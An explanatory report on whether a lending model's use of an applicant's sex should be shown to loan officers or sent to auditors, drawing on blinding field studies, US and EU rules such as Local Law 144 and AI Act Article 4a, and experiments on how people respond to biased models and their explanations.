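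The researchers calculated that a trial of this size would have an 81% chance of detecting the effect if Black and Hispanic arrestees were charged at a rate 2.75 percentage points higher and blinding removed nine-tenths of that gap. It could easily miss a smaller effect. *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?*, an article by the funder, Arnold Ventures, describes a study with up to a dozen offices in California, Missouri and Washington. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently concluded, but the team has not published results.

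### Anonymous CVs in France

Blinding has sometimes worked as hoped in field tests in other settings, but these tests also give reasons for caution. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite studies in which anonymous applications led to more interviews for women and minorities, and in which hiding authors' names from the reviewers of academic papers increased the share by women. They add that the benefit can disappear at the interview, when the employer meets the candidate.

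In France, anonymous CVs made things worse even before the interview. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, ran a randomised experiment with the public employment service. About 1,000 firms with vacancies were invited to take part, and roughly six in ten accepted. The service then sent each of these firms either ordinary CVs or CVs without the top section, which held the name, address, sex, age, photograph and family situation.

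| CVs the firm received | Immigrant background or deprived neighbourhood: chance of interview | Other candidates: chance of interview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 |
| Anonymous | 1 in 22 | 1 in 6 |

The researchers offered two explanations. Participation was voluntary, and the firms that agreed had tended to treat minority candidates relatively well, so anonymity mostly stopped favourable treatment. Employers also seemed to read a weak CV more generously when they knew the candidate's background. A spell of unemployment may be weaker evidence against someone from a neighbourhood with few jobs, but an employer reading an anonymous CV can't take that into account.

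The first explanation limits what the result shows about compulsory blinding, which would also cover the firms that refused. The second applies to the loan applicant. If she took time out to raise children, an officer who knows she is a woman may ask about her employment gap and count it against her less than the model does. An officer with an anonymous file sees only the gap and the −0.5 beside it.

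Some prosecutors also use race to help defendants. Tambornino, in *Justice without Sight?*, describes Hannah Shaffer's study of 336,000 cases in North Carolina. Prosecutors who attributed racial disparities to bias had lower prison rates for Black defendants with criminal records than for similar white defendants, perhaps because they suspected that biased policing had inflated those records. Whether officials should make such corrections is disputed, but a blinding rule would prevent them as well as prejudiced decisions. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender in Alameda County, objected to race-blind charging on related grounds, telling Poggio that the cases reaching prosecutors still come from overpoliced neighbourhoods.

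### "Ban the box" in New Jersey and New York

Hiding one fact can also lead people to guess it from another. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They were meant to help people with convictions, and many supporters hoped they would especially help Black applicants. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a conviction and whether his name was typical of Black or white men.

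When employers could ask about criminal records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After those employers could no longer ask, white applicants received 43% more. The employers were probably using race as a rough substitute for a criminal record, which hurt Black applicants with no convictions.

This experiment shows the danger of withholding a relevant fact while leaving a protected attribute visible. It does not show that hiding race fails, because employers could still infer race. A bank could create a similar situation by giving its officer only "43%, refuse" and the applicant's first name. An officer who wonders why the score is low may attribute it to the applicant's sex, and may imagine a larger effect than −0.5. Walia and colleagues raise a related possibility for race-blind charging. Where most arrestees come from a disadvantaged group, prosecutors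 might assume that every anonymous suspect does and treat them all more harshly.

### Blind decisions on removing children

Nassau County, New York, introduced "blind removals" in child protection more than a decade ago, as California Health Report's *Color Blind Ambition* (2021) describes. After a caseworker investigates a family, a committee decides whether to take the child into care, using a file that omits race and details that could reveal it. A popular TED talk claimed that the Black share of children entering care had fallen from 57% to 21% over five years. Child Welfare Monitor's *Flying blind*, a critical blog post, says those figures were wrong.

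Baron, Goldstein and Ryan (2023), in *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare*, did the first quantitative study of the practice. They found no evidence that it reduced racial disparities in removal decisions, but removals took longer. They argued that the committee came too late in the process to reduce disparities. Black children were much more likely than white children to be investigated in the first place, and among investigated families, removal rates were already similar.

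Later work complicates that explanation. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) found that, among children with the same risk of further maltreatment at home, calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care. The researchers attributed most of that gap to investigators and a minority of it to the staff who screened calls. Similar removal rates can hide unequal treatment if the families under investigation differ in risk. In that case a blind committee might have had some bias to remove, but it would still have relied on a file written by a caseworker who had met the family. If the caseworker's view of the parents affected what went into the file, removing their race would not have corrected that.

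### Hiding the attribute and hiding the model's use of it

The loan officer is in much the same position as that committee, because the score also comes from an earlier stage at which the attribute was visible. All of these field tests hid information from the people making the judgment, which can prevent bias that would have arisen in that judgment. Omitting the sex term from an explanation leaves the bias in the score, because the model has already used the applicant's sex to produce it.

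| What the bank does | What the officer knows | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the full explanation | Her sex, and that it lowered her score | 43% |
| Leaves the sex term out of the explanation | Her sex, if her name or the interview reveals it | 43% |
| Leaves out the term and blinds the file | Neither, if the redaction works | 43% |
| Sets the sex term in the model to zero | Her sex, unless the bank also blinds the file | 55% |

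Only the last option changes the recommendation. The officer is least able to notice that the score treats women differently when the file is blinded as well as the explanation, though this may look like the most careful choice. California's rule has a similar gap. A prosecutor making the blind decision may consider other evidence as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted facts. A bare risk score that took race into account could arguably meet that condition and bring race back into the decision. Lu and Mungan (2026), in *Contagious Discrimination*, argue more broadly that bias from policing and charging can persist despite race-blind rules in the courtroom.

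Keeping the sex term from the officer can still protect some applicants. A woman whose other terms add up to +0.7 is approved despite the sex term, with a total of +0.2 and a 55% chance of repayment. She has nothing to gain from disclosure and could lose her loan if it makes the officer doubt her. Women whose other terms add up to between 0 and +0.5, including the applicant in the example at +0.2, are refused only because of the sex term, and disclosure gives them a chance that the officer will correct the score. Whether disclosure helps more women than it harms depends on how many are in each group and how officers react to it. Laboratory experiments on priming have tried to measure that reaction.

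The more convincing version of this position is to correct the model first and then keep the attribute from the reviewer. Deleting the sex column and retraining may not be enough, because the employment gap can partly stand in for sex, just as neighbourhoods still indicated race after California's required redactions. To check for this, someone must know the applicants' sex and compare outcomes, even if a firewall keeps that from the loan officer. California's rule makes some provision for such checks by requiring counties to collect anonymised data on how often prosecutors changed their blind decisions, along with the suspects' race, and make it available to researchers.

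## The case for sending it to auditors instead

Those who would send the information to an auditor argue that bias is a pattern across cases, so evidence of it should go to someone who can see the pattern and get the model changed. A loan officer who reads "Sex (woman): −0.5" learns about one score, but can't see how the model treats thousands of other women or change the −0.5. The officer can only adjust one decision, by whatever amount seems right. Another officer may adjust by less or not at all, so two women with identical files could get different answers from the same bank. An auditor can measure the effect across all applications and have the bank correct the model for everyone.

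Even well-meaning loan officers would make inconsistent corrections, and they would miss any bias that enters through a proxy such as the employment gap. An auditor who knows the applicants' sex can look for that bias too, and can check whether officers' overrides favour one sex.

### Rules that already separate deciding from checking

Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires some American lenders to collect data on credit applications from small businesses, including the owners' sex, race and ethnicity, and to report it to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), partly to help enforce fair lending law. Employees who take part in a credit decision generally may not see the applicant's answers to the questions about sex, race and ethnicity. This restriction is a *firewall*, a rule or technical barrier that lets one part of an organisation hold data that its decision-makers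 may not see.

The CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on May 1, narrowed the requirement to lenders that make at least 1,000 qualifying loans a year and gave them until January 1, 2028 to comply. But the bureau declined to weaken the firewall, according to Moore & Van Allen's *CFPB Scales Back the Small Business Credit Data Collection Rule*. The firewall has an exception for when a lender determines that an employee "should have access" and cannot feasibly limit that access. The lender must then notify the applicant, as Mondaq's *CFPB Scales Back the Small Business Credit Data Collection Rule* explains. BRG's *CFPB Finalizes Revised Dodd-Frank Section 1071 Rule* notes that this is common in smaller institutions.

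The firewall covers only the data that lenders collect under the rule. It can't stop an officer who meets a business owner from noticing that she is a woman, and it does not apply to personal loans like the one in the running example. Under the revision, lenders also no longer have to report their prices or their reasons for refusal, so a regulator will be able to see that a lender refused more women but will have to ask why. Under a separate CFPB rule, effective July 21, 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise liability for disparate impact, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice burdens a group without sufficient justification, and it is the kind of bias that auditors are best placed to find.

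The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 gives different people different access to medical information about employees. An employer may not ask about disabilities before making a job offer. After the offer, it may require a medical examination if it requires one of everyone entering that kind of job, but it must keep the results in separate, confidential medical files. Supervisors may learn about necessary work restrictions and accommodations, and government officials checking compliance can get the relevant information on request. A warehouse supervisor might therefore know that a worker must not lift heavy boxes but not know the diagnosis. By analogy, the loan officer needs a score with the sex term's effect removed but doesn't need to see the term.

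### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

European law has a more detailed rule for people who look for bias. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data, as an exception, to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. According to its preamble, the way an organisation uses a system can also cause bias. The amendments entered into force on July 27, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

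The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* sets several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people with duties of confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
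- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked for strict limits of this kind in January 2026, the National Law Review reported. Two of the conditions could hinder audits. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties might stop a bank from giving the data to an outside auditor. And if a bank must delete its ethnicity data after correcting a model, it can't use the data a year later to check whether the bias has come back.

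Sex and age are not special categories, so the bank could test its model for sex bias under the ordinary data protection rules. Article 4a permits organisations that only use a high-risk system to look for bias but does not require them to.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic laboratories face a similar problem, because a fingerprint examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed may be more inclined to see a match. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Biased and Biasing* recounts that an official inquiry found that circular reasoning contributed to the error, and that the FBI's laboratory adopted a more linear method partly in response.

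The method is called linear sequential unmasking. The psychologists Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka set out an expanded version in 2021. With a case manager, it works like this:

1. The case manager, who doesn't examine the evidence, reads the whole file and holds back facts that are irrelevant to the examiner's task, such as a confession.
2. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone and records its features.
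3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print.
4. The examiner may revise the first analysis within limits, and has to document any change, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains.

According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, when several pieces of information are relevant, the examiner starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

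A machine's score can itself bias the person who sees it. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared the face of an unknown perpetrator with possible matches, all presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly chose which candidate to describe as having committed similar crimes. In another, they randomly assigned the similarity scores that the technology had supposedly produced. Participants thought that candidates with higher scores looked more like the perpetrator. In the score task, 74% of participants identified one of the innocent people as the perpetrator, compared with 57% in the criminal history task.

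A bank that followed this method would ask its officer to record a view of the application before seeing the 43%. But the method probably suits fingerprints better than loans, because an examiner can see a great deal in a print, while the loan officer has little to go on except the facts the model has already used. Sequential unmasking also lets the decision-maker eventually see all the relevant information, much as race-blind charging does, whereas an auditor's findings need never reach the loan officer.

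### A working design for the bank

The bank could combine these ideas in the following procedure. The deadlines are only illustrations.

1. The system logs each application's inputs, score, full feature attribution and model version. Loan officers can't open the log, and the system records who does.
2. The system recomputes the score with sex neutralised, which means giving every applicant the same value for the sex term.
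3. If neutralising the term changes the recommendation, the system holds the case before it reaches an officer. The auditor has five working days to confirm that the correction worked and release the case.
4. The loan officer sees the corrected score, with the contributions that produced it, and decides the application.
5. The system alerts the auditor if the parity ratio over recent months falls below 0.8, or if officers override the model more often for one sex. The auditor then has 30 days to investigate, and can have the bank change the model, suspend it or reopen past refusals.
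6. The bank tells every applicant that it uses a model. If the auditor finds bias, the bank writes to the people it may have wrongly refused and offers them a new decision.

The AI Act includes parts of this arrangement. Its Article 26, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and generally to keep logs for at least six months. They must tell people that they are subject to such a system, and if they have reason to think that it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the authorities. Six months of logs would be too few for the bank's auditor, because many borrowers default later than that, but banks keep their logs under financial record-keeping rules. The July amendments postponed the rules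 on high-risk systems, so the bank would be acting before it was obliged to.

Neutralising the sex term involves a choice that can decide the applicant's case. Her other terms add up to +0.2.

| Sex term for every applicant | Her total | Chance of repayment | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (score everyone as a man) | +0.2 | 55% | Approve |
| −0.25 (the average, if half of applicants are women) | −0.05 | 49% | Refuse |
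| −0.5 (score everyone as a woman) | −0.3 | 43% | Refuse |

Each option treats women and men with the same finances alike. Scoring everyone as a man raises women's scores and leaves men's unchanged, so the bank would lend to more people and could expect more defaults. Using the average raises women's scores, lowers men's, and keeps the average log-odds where it was. Choosing between them is equivalent to choosing a threshold, since scoring everyone as a man and approving at 50% selects the same people as using the average and approving at 44%. The bank's managers should decide how much risk to take. Under case-level disclosure, each officer who adds back 0.25 or 0.5 remakes that decision for a single applicant.

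The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor recommended the averaging method in 2011. The developer trains the model with the protected attribute in the data, then gives everyone the attribute's average value when scoring. Unlike deleting the sex column, this stops the model from shifting the effect of sex onto the employment gap. But it requires using applicants' sex in training, which an American lender might not be allowed to do.

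### How a filtered explanation can leak the attribute

If a bank skipped the correction and just removed the sex term from the officer's screen, the contributions still shown would no longer add up to the score.

| What the officer sees | Sum of visible terms | Score | What the officer can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score, sex term removed | +0.2 | −0.3 (43%) | A hidden term lowered the score by 0.5 |
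| Original score, sex term folded into the base | −0.3 | −0.3 (43%) | Nothing from one file, but the bases in women's and men's files differ by 0.5 |
| Corrected score, no sex term | +0.2 | +0.2 (55%) | Nothing |

An officer who knew that the bank hid only the sex term could also tell when an anonymous applicant was a woman, because the terms shown would add up to the score for a man but not for a woman. The bank therefore has to correct the score as well as the explanation. The explanation is then complete, because the screen shows every term that affected the corrected score.

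Holding cases can leak information too. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply, and neutralising the sex term changes the recommendation for ten of the women. If the bank held only those ten files, an officer who noticed that a file was late would know that the applicant was a woman. If the bank also held a random 5% of the other files, it would hold about 20 in total, but about three-quarters of them would still be women's, so a delay would still suggest that the applicant was a woman.

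### How many cases an auditor needs

An auditor who compares outcomes has to wait for enough of them. Suppose the bank accepts 60% of men and 48% of women, a parity ratio of exactly 0.8. The standard formula for the number of cases needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the true rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. Each group needs 7.85 × 0.4896 / 0.0144 people, or about 267 women and 267 men.

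| Men accepted | Women accepted | Parity ratio | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 95 |
| 60% | 48% | 0.80 | 267 |
| 60% | 54% | 0.90 | 1,065 |

If the bank gets 100 applications a month, half of them from women, it will take more than five months to collect 534 applications. By then it will have refused about 32 more women than it would have at the men's acceptance rate, and the auditor will still have a one-in-five chance of missing the gap. Testing each month's applications separately would give earlier results but would often miss a real gap. If there were no bias, monthly testing would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. A gap in acceptance rates also doesn't show what caused it. The women may have lower incomes, and adjusting for such differences usually takes more data.

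Bias against small groups takes much longer to detect. For a group that makes up 2% of applicants, the auditor would need about 139 of its members to detect the same gap, which means nearly 7,000 applications in total. This bank would take almost six years to receive that many. A regulator could pool data from many banks, but the pooled figures might hide one bank's bias.

The delay is a serious objection to relying on outcomes alone, but it matters much less for direct bias. An auditor with access to the model can change the recorded sex on old applications and rescore them before the bank uses the model. That test would have found the −0.5 in an afternoon. The delay mainly affects the detection of bias from proxies and from officers' own decisions, which a sex term on the officer's screen would not reveal either.

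### New York City's Local Law 144

New York's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, shows how far a real audit requirement can fall short of this design. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit every year, post a summary on its website and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditor calculates each group's parity ratio relative to the most selected group. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

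Also, the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* points out that employers can properly say the law does not cover them if their human managers play the predominant role. A bank under a similar law could skip the audit by saying that its loan officer plays that role. The applicant would then depend entirely on a reviewer who would not know about the sex term if the bank also filtered the explanation.

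Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits appeared in the first six months. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits, in 44 reports, by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated tools. Companies without an audit are not necessarily breaking the law, since they may have decided that it doesn't cover them, a situation known as "null compliance".

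The published audits did turn up disparities. In 53% of them, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. But Gerchick and colleagues also found serious problems with the data:

- In 83% of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown.
- Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so many audits had no ratios for Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants.
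- An employer may rely on data pooled from other employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data was the employer's own.
- Some auditors used invented test data, and at least one generated applicants' scores with a random-number function.

Missing data can change a result substantially. Suppose a tool selects 60% of men and 48 of the 100 applicants known to be women, for a ratio of 0.8. The sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 32% and the ratio 0.53. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the rate would be 65% and the ratio 1.09. Using this method on the real audits, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes that all the applicants with missing data belong to one group, which is unlikely. When they assumed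 that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

The city's rules do not prevent such problems, because they largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. The city also did little to check the results. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential problems, DLA Piper reports. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote, although fines can reach $1,500 per violation per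 day.

Enforcement may now improve. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement who has made algorithmic decisions an early focus.

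The law's poor results are strong evidence that a duty to publish ratios achieves little when employers decide whether it applies and nobody checks. They are weaker evidence against the design above, in which the auditor can examine the model and have it changed. But New York's lawmakers also wanted employers to check their tools for bias, and their law still produced poor results.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

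Amsterdam tested a model much more thoroughly and acted on the results. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes Smart Check, a model the city built to select welfare applications for investigation. The developers gave it 15 inputs and left out sex, age and nationality. In the city's tests, it still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank.

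In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias had reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did not clearly perform better than the caseworkers. The city abandoned the project that November.

Smart Check took no protected attributes as inputs, so telling caseworkers which ones it relied on would have achieved nothing. The city found the bias by comparing outcomes between groups, and it could stop the model after a short pilot. This supports the case for auditors better than anything in New York. The pilot also shows that a correction for bias can fail outside the test data or disadvantage a different group, so one audit before launch is not enough. Some of the reversal in the bias may have been chance, because a pilot of that size can contain only a modest number of wrongly flagged people from each group.

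The city was checking its own model and was willing to give up a project it had paid for, but a company that earns money from a model might be less willing to give one up.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, employers hire their own auditors, so the auditors have a reason not to upset their clients. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. They also warn that an auditor could choose the data or model that gives the most flattering figures. The bank's internal auditor would have similar incentives, and might also have worked with the people who built the model.

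*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. A regulator could assign and pay the auditors of lending models in the same way. Fairness is harder to recheck than a smokestack reading, though, because two honest auditors can choose different measures and reach different conclusions.

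Publicly funded auditors would still face outside pressure. The CFPB's 2026 rules and the change of approach at New York's consumer department suggest that the strength of public oversight depends heavily on who is in office. A loan officer who can see that the model relied on sex can at least question it in years when regulators aren't checking.

### The officer who still has to answer for the decision

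Sending the information to auditors instead leaves the loan officer responsible for decisions without full knowledge of the model, the problem that Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes. Supporters of auditing can reply that, in the design above, the bank has already removed the sex term from the score, so the officer can explain the score honestly from what is on the screen. The bank could also let officers refer any case to the auditor without giving a reason, and make the auditor answerable for bias in the model.

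The reply fails if the bank hides the term without correcting the score, or if the auditor doesn't actually audit the model. The applicant would then get a biased refusal from an officer who had no way to notice the bias. She would have been better off with an officer who could see the −0.5.

The design also suits lending better than medicine. A bank can remove the effect of sex from a credit score and accept some loss of accuracy. A heart-risk score that ignored a patient's sex could lead to the wrong treatment, and the doctor needs to know the patient's sex in any case. An auditor could still check whether the model makes more mistakes for women, but hiding the sex term from the doctor would achieve little.

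## Whether reviewers correct a model that they can see used a protected attribute

The case for telling the loan officer rests on the assumption that an officer who reads "Sex (woman): −0.5" will discount it. In experiments mostly from 2023 and 2024, researchers tested this assumption by giving people recommendations from biased models, with and without explanations, and comparing their decisions. People often recognise that a model is unfair when they can see that it used sex or race, but this doesn't reliably make their own decisions fairer. In some experiments, explanations made decisions less fair.

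Some earlier work measured only whether people recognised unfairness. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The workers then saw a model's prediction with one of four kinds of explanation, and rated how fairly the model had made it. One kind stated whether the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. This explanation lowered fairness ratings only among workers who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third thought it fair or were neutral. A loan officer who thinks a lender may reasonably consider sex might likewise see nothing unfair in a model that used it.

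The workers in that study made no decision after reading the explanation, so the results cannot show whether those who objected would have acted on their objection.

### Loan predictions with a bar for gender

Goyal and colleagues measured whether participants recognized the model's bias and what they decided. Each of the 350 American participants judged 20 applicants for small loans, in two rounds of ten. They saw the model's prediction for each applicant and then gave their own, on a five-point scale from "definitely late" to "definitely complete". The model was biased against women, directly through a gender input for 119 participants and indirectly through the applicant's college for the other 231. About six in ten participants also saw an explanation with a bar for each feature.

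After the first round, everyone received the bias disclosure about the 80% rule. About half the participants in the college condition also received a *correlation disclosure*, the chart linking colleges with women. The rest of that group read only that models can discriminate through proxies, for example by using zip codes as a proxy for race.

The table gives the estimated effect of each kind of information. Bold figures were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

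| Information added | Route of the bias | Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | Women predicted to repay on time | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | Gender | **−0.89** | **−13 points** | **−0.13** |
| Explanation alone | College | +0.11 | **−7 points** | **−0.10** |
| Bias disclosure, no explanation | Gender | −0.29 | +6 points | +0.09 |
| Bias disclosure, no explanation | College | −0.21 | +3 points | +0.04 |
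| Bias and correlation disclosure, no explanation | College | **−0.42** | +8 points | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosure, with explanation | Gender | −0.01 | **+8 points** | +0.09 |
| Bias disclosure, with explanation | College | **−0.43** | **+7 points** | **+0.10** |
| Bias and correlation disclosure, with explanation | College | **−0.66** | **+10 points** | **+0.16** |

When the bias was direct, the explanation helped people notice it but made their decisions less equal. Participants who saw a gender bar rated the model almost a point less fair than those who saw no bars, but they predicted on-time repayment for about 13 fewer of every 100 women. Their predictions for men did not change significantly. When the bias came through colleges, the explanation did not help people notice it and still lowered women's acceptance.

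All participants in the gender condition could read each applicant's gender in the profile, whether or not they saw an explanation. The drop therefore came from seeing how the model used gender, or perhaps from the extra attention the bar drew to it, and not from learning that an applicant was a woman.

The bias disclosure had no significant effect on participants without an explanation. Someone who knows only that a model disadvantages women doesn't know which predictions to overturn. When participants had an explanation, the disclosure raised women's acceptance in both conditions. The correlation disclosure helped people recognise indirect bias even without an explanation, but it significantly improved their decisions only when they also had one.

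Most of this improvement only undid the harm the explanation had done. Goyal and colleagues also compared participants who had both an explanation and the disclosures with those who had neither. Participants with both rated the model as less fair, but the two groups' parity ratios differed by at most 0.03 in either direction, which was not significant. Participants in every condition made fairer decisions than the model alone, whose ratio was 0.67. People already corrected some of the bias without help, and the explanation led them to correct less of it.

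Participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. Many who saw the gender bar said they had tried to ignore gender, and those who mentioned it when judging a woman tended to answer "complete" or "neutral". Others treated the bars as a tally. One participant agreed that a woman would repay late because there seemed to be "more negatives than positives", although the positives would have outweighed the negatives without the gender bar. The same is true of the running example, where the applicant's other terms add up to +0.2. In the college condition, some participants counted a women's college against an applicant, as the model did, and wrote that the applicant hadn't gone to a good college. Even after the disclosures, one participant wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

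Several features of the experiment limit what it shows about a loan officer:

- Participants predicted repayment and did not decide whether to lend. Someone could think it wrong to refuse a woman because of her sex and still predict that she would repay late.
- The researchers had assigned gender so that women in the data repaid on time less often than men. Participants who followed the gender bar therefore became more accurate, by about 4 percentage points, as their decisions became less equal.
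- The researchers counted "neutral" as agreement with the model. A participant who distrusted a prediction that a woman would repay late, and chose "neutral" for that reason, counted as accepting it.
- Every participant received the bias disclosure between rounds, so practice could explain some of the change. The disclosure also stated that decision-makers *should* follow the 80% rule, which is an instruction as well as information.

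The finding that explanations have a negative effect comes from comparing randomly assigned groups in the first round, so it doesn't depend on the comparison between rounds. The evidence that a bias disclosure can reverse this effect is weaker. A bank that used such a disclosure would probably have to tell officers what to do about the bias as well as how large it was.

### Bids for rooms from Black and white hosts

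A different task produced a similar result. Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, asked online workers to act as travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York. Participants saw real Airbnb listings with 21 features, including the host's race, and a photograph of someone of that race. They had to guess the lowest price the host would accept. If a client had a budget of $200 and the host would accept $120, a bid of $140 would earn the agent half of the remaining $60. A bid of $110 would fail and earn nothing.

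The researchers analysed the bids of 459 participants in five groups. A control group had no AI. The other four groups saw an AI model's estimate of the host's price. The model had either high or low racial bias, and its estimate came either with or without an explanation. The explanation coloured each feature red if it raised the estimate and blue if it lowered it, with darker colours for larger effects. The high-bias model's explanations consistently showed that having a Black host lowered the estimate by a relatively large amount.

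Wang and colleagues measured each participant's average bid to Black hosts minus their average bid to white hosts, as a share of the client's budget. The median was close to zero with the low-bias model and −0.082 with the high-bias one, or about $16 less for Black hosts on a $200 budget. Explanations also widened the gap, from −0.011 to −0.023 across all listings. For two very similar listings whose hosts differed in race, explanations moved the median from zero to −0.036, or about $7 less for the Black host on the same budget.

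The effect of explanations is less certain than the effect of the model's bias. The figures for explanations combine the low-bias and high-bias models. When the researchers compared the groups in pairs, they found no significant difference between the high-bias groups that did and didn't see explanations. The experiment is good evidence that explanations failed to protect Black hosts, but weaker evidence that they made matters worse.

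The experiment also showed that people may follow a biased model selectively. The researchers measured how far each bid moved from the control group's average towards the AI's estimate. If the control group bid $150 on average and the AI estimated $120, a bid of $135 had moved halfway. When the high-bias model's estimate was below the control group's average, participants moved further towards it for Black hosts than for white hosts. The low-bias model produced almost no such difference. Explanations seemed to strengthen the pattern, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. A loan officer who behaved the same way would accept a model's low scores for women more readily than its low scores for men, which would add to the bias already in the scores.

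Participants then bid on ten more listings without the AI. The five groups no longer differed significantly, so people did not seem to carry the model's bias into their own judgments. But they had seen only ten of the model's estimates and had not yet learned whether any of their bids had succeeded, so they had little reason to think its patterns were worth copying. Wang and colleagues caution that longer exposure might have a different effect. A loan officer, for example, might use the same model every day for years.

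### Gendered words in short biographies

In one experiment, an explanation that revealed the use of gender led people to resist the model. Schoeffer and colleagues had 600 people sort 14 biographies into professors and teachers, and gave everyone the same AI recommendations. A third saw no explanation, a third saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "students", and a third saw highlights on words that predicted gender. The gender-predicting words included pronouns and words like "husband", as well as words that are only correlated with gender, such as "dance" and "engineering".

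The researchers chose biographies in which the AI's mistakes followed stereotypes.

| Person | AI's recommendation | Correct? | Number of biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | Teacher | Yes | 3 |
| Woman, professor | Teacher | No | 3 |
| Woman, professor | Professor | Yes | 1 |
| Man, professor | Professor | Yes | 3 |
| Man, teacher | Professor | No | 3 |
| Man, teacher | Teacher | Yes | 1 |

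Participants who saw gendered words overrode the AI more often than those who saw job-related words, and their overrides tended to go against the stereotype, labelling more women as professors and more men as teachers. But they were no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Accuracy was 59% without an explanation, 57% with job-related words and 58% with gendered words, with no significant differences. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 57%.

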